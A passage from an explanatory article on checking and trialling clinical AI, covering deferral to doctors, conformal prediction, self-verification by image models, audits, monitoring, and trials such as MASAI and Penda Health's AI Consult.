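They then let CoDoC learn from the same cases they used to test it, which is not a fair test but gives an upper limit on its performance. Even then, it hardly improved on those two products. Both were much better than the radiologists, so there were probably few scores at which asking a radiologist would have helped. A hospital could run the same calculation on its own cases before it spends money on deferral. More recently, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*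 applied a similar idea to liver scarring and reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%.

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, got a less encouraging result for ordinary deferral, in which a program assigns each case to either the AI or an unassisted radiologist. They used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9%, and radiologists with AI 92.3%. Ordinary deferral was right 92.0% of the time, no better than the AI alone. When the program could also send a case to a radiologist along with the AI's opinion, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and radiologists had to read only 38% of cases.

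Surprisingly, the best version did equally well when given only the disease in question and no information about the patient's image. If that holds up, a hospital might be able to use a short list instead of a program to decide which findings the AI reads alone, which go to a radiologist, and when the radiologist should see the AI's opinion. But the dataset is small, and Sun and colleagues merged the readings of up to ten radiologists into one imaginary reader, so no real radiologist has achieved these results.

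Simulations like CoDoC's also assume that doctors judge a deferred case just as they would if the hospital had no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. The researchers already knew the diagnoses, so they could find the AI's errors more reliably than any real deferral system can. They replaced every wrong prediction (and a few correct ones) with the message "the model defers to you".

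For the conditions where the AI was wrong, clinicians working without it chose the right treatment 62% of the time. Seeing the wrong predictions lowered this to 50%. Hiding these predictions partly restored their accuracy, but the clinicians left more patients who needed treatment untreated than they had without AI. This increase was largest among clinicians who hadn't used AI in practice before.

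All of them had confirmed beforehand that a deferral gave no information about whether the patient had the condition. Perhaps they still found the missing prediction mildly reassuring, though the experiment can't establish the reason. In respiratory failure, undertreatment may be the more dangerous mistake. A hospital therefore has to test how its doctors respond to deferred cases, as well as whether the software defers the right ones.

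### Conformal prediction

A threshold that worked on old cases comes with no guarantee. Conformal prediction provides one by returning a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single diagnosis. The set contains the right one at a rate that the user chooses, such as 90%. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works like this:

1. Train the model on some of the data, and keep n other cases with known diagnoses for calibration.
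2. For each calibration case, calculate the score s = 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the share of misses the user accepts, and the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the quantile, q.
4. For a new patient, return every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − q.

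With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th score is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. Suppose the model gives a skin lesion a 70% probability of being a mole, 22% of being a melanoma and 8% of being a harmless growth. The output is "mole or melanoma", and the dermatologist checks the lesion. If the model gives "mole" 97%, the output is just "mole", and the clinic might decide that she doesn't need to check it.

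The guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(the true diagnosis is in the set) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

where the upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. The proof is short. If the new patient comes from the same source as the calibration patients, his score is equally likely to land at any of the n + 1 positions in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 90 of 100 is therefore 90%. The model doesn't have to be good for this to work. A bad model just returns longer lists, which send more patients to the doctor.

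Unfortunately, the guarantee is an average over all patients. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 93.3% of most patients but only 60% of one tenth of them, the overall figure is still

0.9 × 93.3% + 0.1 × 60% = 90%

The watch repairer is worse off, because only 1% of the patients in the test of his software were men. If the sets were right for 90.9% of women, they could be wrong for every man and still be right for 90% of patients overall.

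Developers can calibrate separately for each group, but each group needs enough cases. With fewer than nine men and a 90% target, k is larger than n, and the only set that keeps the guarantee is the one containing every possible answer. For the watch repairer, that set would include both his cancer returning and it not returning, which is correct but doesn't help him. With 20 men, the method can rule out some answers, but because 20 cases may be unrepresentative, there is about a 5% chance that the sets would contain the correct answer for less than 78% of men.

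The 90% guarantee is an average over all patients, so the error rate can be higher among those who get a single diagnosis. Suppose a clinic accepts every single-diagnosis set unchecked and sends the longer sets to doctors. If 100 of 1,000 sets miss the right diagnosis, and all 100 are among the 500 sets with a single diagnosis, then 20% of the unchecked sets are wrong, although the guarantee holds. The clinic therefore needs to measure the error rate of single-diagnosis sets separately.

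The guarantee also lapses if new patients differ from the calibration patients. Statisticians call the required condition exchangeability, and *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that it may not hold when a system is used at an outside site.

### Models that check their own answers

Software could also check the outputs and leave the doctor only those that fail. This is appealing because an answer can be easier to check than to find. For instance, it may take a page to solve an equation but only one line to test a proposed solution.

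*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this applies to medical images. It used five sets of questions with known answers and six fairly small, freely available models that answer questions about images. Each model answered a question and then, in a new session, judged whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71% of the wrong answers.

Each of the six models also judged wrong answers from all six, with the sources hidden. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own.

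Jin and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither worked. When they hid the proposed answer and had the model solve the problem again, it repeated the same or a compatible mistake 79% of the time on questions it had got wrong. They also tried existing techniques that make a model rely more on the image, but the false acceptance rate remained at around 60% or more. Checking an answer about an image seems to be much the same task as producing one, so a model that misread the scan once tends to misread it again.

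MirageCheck tests a model's answer by asking it a narrower question. Suppose the model has answered that a lung has collapsed. It answers again without seeing its first answer, and this time might say that fluid has built up around the lung. The program then identifies a visible feature that would distinguish the two, such as whether the lower edge of the lung area is dark or white. In a new session, the model looks for that feature without seeing either answer. The program keeps the original answer only if the recorded observation supports it.

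This reduced the share of wrong answers accepted to 39.5%. But the published averages imply that the checker also accepted fewer right answers, about 62% compared with 84% before. The table shows what these rates would mean for the clinic with 1,000 outputs and 50 errors.

| Method | Outputs sent to doctors | Errors among them | Errors that pass unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checks its own answers | 166 | 14 | 36 |
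| MirageCheck | 391 | 30 | 20 |
| Confidence threshold (invented example) | 200 | 35 | 15 |

With MirageCheck, doctors would have to check 391 outputs, and only about one in 13 would be wrong. That is hardly better than picking outputs at random, where one in 20 would be wrong.

These models answered only about 41% of the questions correctly, so more accurate models may also be better checkers, and the rates may not apply in a clinic with fewer errors. But a company that says its product "verifies its own answers" should have to report how many wrong answers the check misses. The results also support using a different model as the checker, as the researchers did for the traffic-light ratings in the trial with nudges.

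### Checking a draft against the record

Software can check a drafted note for errors by comparing it with the patient's record. A program splits the draft into single statements, searches the record for entries about each one, and marks it as supported, contradicted or not found. VeriFact, which Chung and others described in 2025, checks AI-written clinical text against health records.

Suppose a discharge summary with 20 statements says that the patient is allergic to penicillin and takes 5 mg of a blood thinner twice a day, but the record lists no allergy and a dose of 2.5 mg. The program marks both statements, and the doctor can start with those two. Checking doses doesn't require a language model, since ordinary software can compare two lists of drugs.

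The program can only be as accurate as the record, though. If the record still lists 2.5 mg but the doctor raised the dose this morning, the program marks a correct statement. If the patient mentioned a new symptom during the visit, the record won't contain it yet, so the program also needs a recording or transcript. The program also misses omissions unless it goes through the record and checks that the summary includes what it should. That is harder, because someone has to define which of several hundred entries matter.

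The checker may also miss errors caused by ambiguous abbreviations such as "NAD". If it expands one in the same wrong way as the draft, it will mark the statement as supported, and a doctor who sees a tick has less reason to look. A hospital could avoid this by having the program flag every abbreviation that has more than one meaning.

### Looking for weaknesses in advance

Other tools examine the system as a whole rather than individual outputs. One is Kuhn and Buettner's ModelAuditor, a language model that uses testing software to audit programs that interpret medical images. The user supplies the program, some images with known diagnoses, and a description of where the program will be used, such as rural practices that photograph moles with smartphones.

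Two copies of the language model then debate which performance measures matter and which changes are likely in that setting. They can choose from 22 kinds of simulated change, including different lighting, blur, image compression and tissue stains. ModelAuditor applies the chosen changes to a sample of the images, measures how much performance drops, and writes a report with suggestions. The audit takes up to ten minutes on a laptop and costs about 50 US cents.

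Kuhn and Buettner retrained models as the reports suggested and tested them on real data from elsewhere.

| Task | Trained on | Tested on | Result of the suggested retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cancer cells in lymph node tissue | Slides from some hospitals | Slides from another hospital | Recovered up to 15% of the lost accuracy |
| Classifying skin lesions | Images from Vienna | Images from an Australian practice | Improved the Brier score, which measures errors in predicted probabilities, by up to 25% |
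| Finding disease on chest X-rays | One large collection | A collection from other hospitals | Consistent improvement in AUC |

Overall, this reportedly recovers 15% to 25% of the lost performance, so most of the loss remains. A hospital usually can't retrain a commercial product, but it could use the audit to decide what to test on its own patients, or to tell staff that photographs need good lighting.

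The audit's report also needs checking, because its plain-language warnings can understate the danger. According to ModelAuditor's warning, the melanoma classifier would miss one in three melanomas under typical clinic lighting. But the same audit had measured a sensitivity of 0.47 after a modest change in brightness, which means missing more than half. Kuhn and Buettner acknowledge that no catalogue of simulated changes can be complete, and also recommend continuous monitoring.

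### Estimating performance without outcomes

Monitoring is slow when outcomes take months or years to appear, so statisticians have developed ways to estimate accuracy from the software's outputs alone. One is to average the confidence scores. Suppose the software gives 600 answers with 98% confidence, 300 with 90% and 100 with 70%. If the scores are well calibrated, about 588 + 270 + 70 = 928 of the 1,000 answers should be right, or 92.8%. If the average falls to 85% the next month, the hospital has an early warning that accuracy may have fallen too.

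This works only if the scores remain calibrated on the new patients, and whether they do is part of what the hospital wants to find out. The melanoma classifier that ModelAuditor examined stated confidence that differed from its actual accuracy by 11 percentage points on average, mostly because the classifier was overconfident, so an estimate of this kind could have been 11 points too high. In Kopanitsa's sepsis system, calibration deteriorated first.

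Another method uses the number of flags. Suppose a screening system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 1% of the people screened have the disease. It normally flags 585 of every 10,000. One month it flags 925. If sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, the hospital can calculate how common the disease has become:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.0925 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 5%

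In that case 450 of the 925 flags are correct, or 49%. If instead the disease is as rare as before and a new scanner has made the software raise more false alarms, only 90 of the flags are correct, or about 10%.

Both explanations produce the same number of flags, so no calculation based on that number alone can distinguish them. The estimate depends on an assumption about what has changed, and testing that assumption requires some real outcomes, though not many here. If the hospital follows up 50 of the flagged people, it should find about 24 with the disease under the first explanation and about 5 under the second. Estimates made without outcomes are most useful for showing a hospital when to spend money on a follow-up like this.

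### Autonomy in stages

A hospital could also let software do more as evidence of its reliability accumulates. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes three levels of authority. At the lowest, the software only monitors and flags discrepancies. Once its reliability has been confirmed, it may make recommendations, all of which people review. It may act by itself only after convincing evidence of safe, stable behaviour, and then only in narrowly defined tasks under continued supervision.

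They also list measures that could provide the evidence, including how far stated confidence differs from accuracy, how long reviews take and how often reviewers change an output. But the framework is only a concept, and they set no thresholds and report no tests. All three authors are affiliated with the company healthPrecision.

Suppose a hospital wants software to send patients letters about normal blood results without review, provided that fewer than one letter in 1,000 contains a serious error. To be 95% confident of this, it would need to review about 3,000 letters in a row with no serious errors. At two minutes each, that would take 100 hours of careful reading. This is a lot of work, but the hospital could then stop reviewing every letter until a substantial software update, when it would have to repeat the test.

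The rate at which reviewers change outputs can badly understate the software's error rate. If 50 of 1,000 letters are wrong and reviewers catch 15.8% of them, they change about 8 letters, and the software appears to be right 99.2% of the time instead of 95%. If this rate is used to decide when checking can be reduced, the software will qualify sooner when reviewers are less attentive.

The hospital can correct for this by planting errors. If staff add 100 known errors to the drafts and reviewers catch 16 of them, then the drafts probably contained about 50 real errors, of which reviewers caught 8. This estimate assumes that planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Someone has to remove the other 84 planted errors before the letters go out.

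Zabolotnii and colleagues also want to reduce the work of human reviewers by passing doubtful cases from cheap models to better ones before a person sees them. This might reduce false alarms, but the evidence is mixed. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a study by Fanconi and van der Schaar in which passing medical questions to better models based on confidence was no more cost-effective.

### When the confidence score stops working

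Each of these methods needs its own test on the hospital's patients and with its doctors. The hospital has to know how many errors fall below the deferral threshold, how many wrong answers the checking program accepts, and whether the conformal sets contain the right diagnosis as often as they should. These results can go out of date, as can test results for the original system.

Distribution shift can distort a model's confidence scores as well as its answers, so the scores are least dependable when they are most needed. A pneumonia detector that has learned to rely on a printed label will be very confident that any X-ray with that label shows pneumonia, including X-rays of healthy patients at a hospital that labels every image. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), which tests the stated confidence of models that read brain scans, notes that deferral methods usually tune their scores on data similar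 to the data they will be used on, and that their decisions can shift when a disease becomes more or less common. The rule for brain tumours that set aside the least certain 5% of scans has never been tested on unusual or poor-quality images.

A mammography AI became less accurate when it was moved from Britain to an American screening centre, but CoDoC still improved on both the AI and the radiologists. CoDoC had first been retrained on when to defer to radiologists, using 8,783 local cases with known outcomes. A small hospital may not have that many, although the researchers report some improvement with as few as 40.

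In the clinic with 1,000 outputs, suppose a new scanner doubles the number of errors from 50 to 100, but the 200 least certain outputs, which doctors check, contain only 40 of them, up from 35. Doctors who catch 90% of the errors they see will find 36 instead of 31 or 32, so they will notice little change. Errors among the 800 unchecked outputs, however, will have risen from 15 to 60.

Someone has to check a random sample of the software's confident outputs to notice this change. If they check 90 and raise an alarm at five or more errors, they have about an 81% chance of detecting the change and a 3% chance of a false alarm, provided they recognise every error. At ten minutes per output, this takes 15 hours, and one sample serves every doctor who uses the system.

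## Trials that test doctor and system together

A hospital can test its deferral threshold, its checking program and its doctors separately and still not know how many patients get the right diagnosis when all three work together. To find out, it has to test the whole procedure: which patients it covers, what the software does, what the doctor sees and who has the final say.

The accuracy of a doctor and of a system, measured separately, doesn't determine how accurate they are together. Suppose a radiologist finds 80% of cancers, software finds 90%, and their misses are independent. A clinic that recalls every woman flagged by either finds 98% of the cancers. If it recalls only women flagged by both, it finds 72%. If the radiologist makes the final decision, and she keeps all her own findings but dismisses half of the software's correct flags on cancers she missed, the clinic finds 89%.

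A trial that compares whole procedures measures the combined performance of doctor and software, including the effects of automation bias and ignored advice. A radiologist who then follows the better procedure needs to know that her clinic works the way the trial did and has similar patients, but she doesn't have to establish how reliable the software is by itself.

### One reader or two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need two readers. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported or standard reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The software, Transpara version 1.7, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One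 radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could use the software's output when looking for cancer.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. AI-supported reading found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading found 5.1, a difference that could just about be due to chance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that the reading workload fell by 44.3%. If workload means the number of readings, 1,000 women needed about 1,114 readings instead of the usual 2,000, so only about one woman in nine had a second reader.

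The risk was that a single reader would miss more cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts interval cancers, those that screening doesn't detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The table combines figures from The ASCO Post, epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

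| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial showed what it was designed to show, that the new procedure wasn't worse by more than a fixed margin. It didn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the true figure could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher.

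The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret because finding more harmless cancers also raises it. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers. The AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening or never caused trouble. Finding a dangerous cancer two years sooner is valuable, but finding a harmless one leads to unnecessary treatment. In the early analysis, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, meaning they hadn't invaded the surrounding tissue, and some of these never do. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel is more optimistic, because most of the extra cancers in the full trial were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes.

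Still, if a woman asks why only one doctor looked at her mammogram, the radiologist can give a good answer without knowing how often a score of 7 is wrong. In a trial of more than 100,000 women, this procedure met its safety margin for missed cancers and found more cancers at screening.

MASAI's result applies only to the way the trial used the software. It didn't test the arrangement that *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes, in which AI reads the images in addition to two radiologists. That arrangement might find more cancers, but it doesn't reduce the number of readings radiologists do.

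### No specialist in the room

LumineticsCore, the diabetic eye software whose maker accepts liability for its results, reads images without a specialist. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care practices. None had previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, the damage diabetes does to the retina. The maker paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to it until the trial ended.

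Members of the practices' own staff took the photographs. They had never photographed an eye before and got four hours of training. The procedure had four steps:

1. The operator takes two photographs of each eye.
2. The software rates their quality within seconds, and the operator has up to three attempts to get it right.
3. If the images are still too poor, she widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and has three more attempts.
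4. The software reports that it has detected more than mild disease, that it hasn't, or that the images aren't good enough.

Certified photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded them. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software detected 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5%. If the software had been wrong about all 40 people without an expert grading, sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

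An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to photographs taken by novices, a more demanding comparison and less selective recruitment. A practice that relied on the laboratory figure would have expected the system to miss 3 of every 100 sick patients, not 13. This is a strong reason to test the procedure as well as the algorithm.

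Without a specialist present, the two kinds of error have very different consequences. Of the 238 people with a positive result, 65 didn't have the disease, but an eye specialist would discover this at the next appointment. Of the 581 people cleared, 25 did have the disease and wouldn't be due for another examination for a year. The software also couldn't grade the images of 33 people, 10 of whom had the disease, so it would be unwise to send such patients home without a referral.

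The software looks for one disease, whereas an ophthalmologist might notice others. It didn't flag six people with a change in the optic nerve that can indicate glaucoma, and Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of them had it. But many patients wouldn't have seen an ophthalmologist anyway, since fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a later randomised trial, ACCESS, in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people completing their screening to 100%. The pivotal trial measured only accuracy, so it can't show whether patients kept more of their sight.

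### A language model that checks the clinician

At Penda Health in Kenya, the clinician decides and the AI checks her work. Penda runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, sends an officer's notes to GPT-4o whenever she moves on from a key field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell means there is advice she can open. A red alert interrupts her until she acknowledges it, but she can then leave her decision unchanged. Njeri, an officer, told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have missed a child's condition, which a specialist later confirmed.

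*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the officers in each clinic and ran it silently for the rest. Doctors then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved the tool. In the main seven weeks, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the raters found a diagnostic error in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and a treatment error in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it.

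These results need some caution because OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. Two raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. The raters saw only the notes, and officers with the tool wrote longer ones. An officer who examines a child carefully but writes a single line may look careless, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Ratings from people who have met the patient would be a better test. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used such ratings at two Nigerian clinics. Doctors there treated the same patients as the health workers and judged the workers' plans without knowing which ones AI had helped with.

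Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a separate randomised trial at Penda, funded by the Gates Foundation, to address the larger question of whether patients got better. The main outcome in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* was treatment failure, meaning that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

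| | First study | Later trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | 30 January to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
| Size | Nearly 40,000 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Encouragement to act on alerts | Coaching and personal scores from March | No added incentives |
| Patients who did badly, with the tool | 3.8% not feeling better after about a week | 2.2% treatment failure within 14 days |
| Patients who did badly, without it | 4.3% | 2.0% |
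| Median consultation, with the tool | 16.4 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Median consultation, without it | 13.0 minutes | 11 minutes |

Neither difference in patient outcomes was statistically significant. In the later trial, the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the two groups had different proportions of patients from each clinic. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% in the other. After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with an uncertainty range from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

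The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* leads with the improvement in decisions. Reviewers in the trial did rate the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as better, but they too were judging notes. Better decisions may also make little difference to most of these patients within two weeks, since nearly all of them recovered without the tool.

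### Does reversing the roles lighten the load?

When the model checks the clinician's work, rather than the other way around, her job is easier in one respect. She has already examined the patient and only has to reconsider her own decision when an alert appears. If the model misses her mistake, the patient is usually no worse off than without it, unless the clinician has become less careful because she expects the model to catch her errors.

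But the officer now has alerts to deal with. At the end of the first study, about 35% of visits with the tool still began with a red alert, down from 45%. For an officer who sees 30 patients a day, that would be ten or eleven visits. The extra 3.4 minutes per visit would add more than an hour and a half to her day. The later trial found almost no extra time, perhaps partly because nobody was pressing the officers to act on the alerts.

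Keeping the number of alerts tolerable took a lot of work. Early versions raised red alerts over details of the medical history that Penda's officers don't normally record. In testing, acknowledging one alert could trigger another, sometimes setting off a run of inappropriate pop-ups. Penda corrected both problems, but officers still ignored many alerts until it introduced coaching and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20%, against 40% among officers who couldn't see the alerts.

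In the later trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought the officer's response was justified in 28% of cases. The problem was mostly that officers didn't use good advice, which a test of GPT-4o alone would not have shown.

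The green tick doesn't remove the reliability gap either. In the first study, raters found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits where the diagnosis ended on green, and treatment errors in 33.6% of visits where the treatment ended on green. An officer who takes green to mean "correct" will often be wrong. Because Penda ran the study, it can at least tell its officers these rates.

### What one trial can't cover

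MASAI compared AI-supported mammogram reading with reading by two radiologists. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to eliminate, and the trial doesn't show what the software would add there. Penda's instructions to GPT-4o included Kenyan guidelines and the medicines and tests its clinics could provide. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the same tool might help more in a rural clinic with weaker supervision, but it might help less if the clinic can't carry out the tool's advice.

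Trials can also miss rare harms. Six patients died during the later Penda trial, and reviewers attributed none of the deaths to the tool. But an analysis for the trial suggested that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

Conversational systems are even harder to test as a fixed procedure. GPT-4o writes free text, but AI Consult limits it to a colour, a reason and a suggested action, at set points in the visit. A therapy chatbot has no such limits, and each reply depends on what the patient has just written. Agweyu and colleagues cite two randomised chatbot trials from 2026, but a trial's average result can't show how a chatbot will respond in an unusual conversation that no participant had.

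### When the model changes after the trial

The later Penda trial finished enrolling in July 2025. By the time its results came out a year later, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with newer models. Agweyu and colleagues call their findings "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability". If every trial describes a model that has since been replaced, waiting for one may seem pointless.

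Some trials are fast. Korom and colleagues detected a drop in errors within seven weeks, and the later trial enrolled all its patients in twelve weeks. Most of the delay came afterwards, in analysis and publication.

The procedure can also stay fixed while the model changes. Penda built AI Consult so that it could swap models while keeping the same triggers, colours and rules. Penda could run a new model beside the old one, without showing its alerts to officers, and compare the two models' alerts on the same patients. If red alerts rose from 350 to 500 per 1,000 visits, Penda would know that it had to adjust the threshold before officers started using the new model.

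A screening programme can do something similar with stored images. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared MASAI's version of Transpara with the newer version 2.1. The old version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the new one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the number of these cancers seen by only one reader would fall from 129 to 65 per 1,000. The new version did no better on interval cancers, giving the top score to 44.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for the old one. A programme would also need to know how many healthy women get the top score, since each of them needs a second reading.

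This can't show how people will react to the new version. If a new model words its warnings more persuasively, Penda's officers might follow more of its advice, including more of the 4% that is unsafe or inappropriate. Penda could test that by giving the new model to half its officers for a few weeks.

Some updates change the procedure and need their own trial. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes one such trial. The maker of the retinopathy software had paired a new version with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one photograph per eye, and it funded a new study that enrolled participants at eight practices over nine months.

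Breast screening can't move that quickly because interval cancers take up to two years to appear. A programme that switches to a new version has to rely on stored images at first and keep counting interval cancers after the switch.
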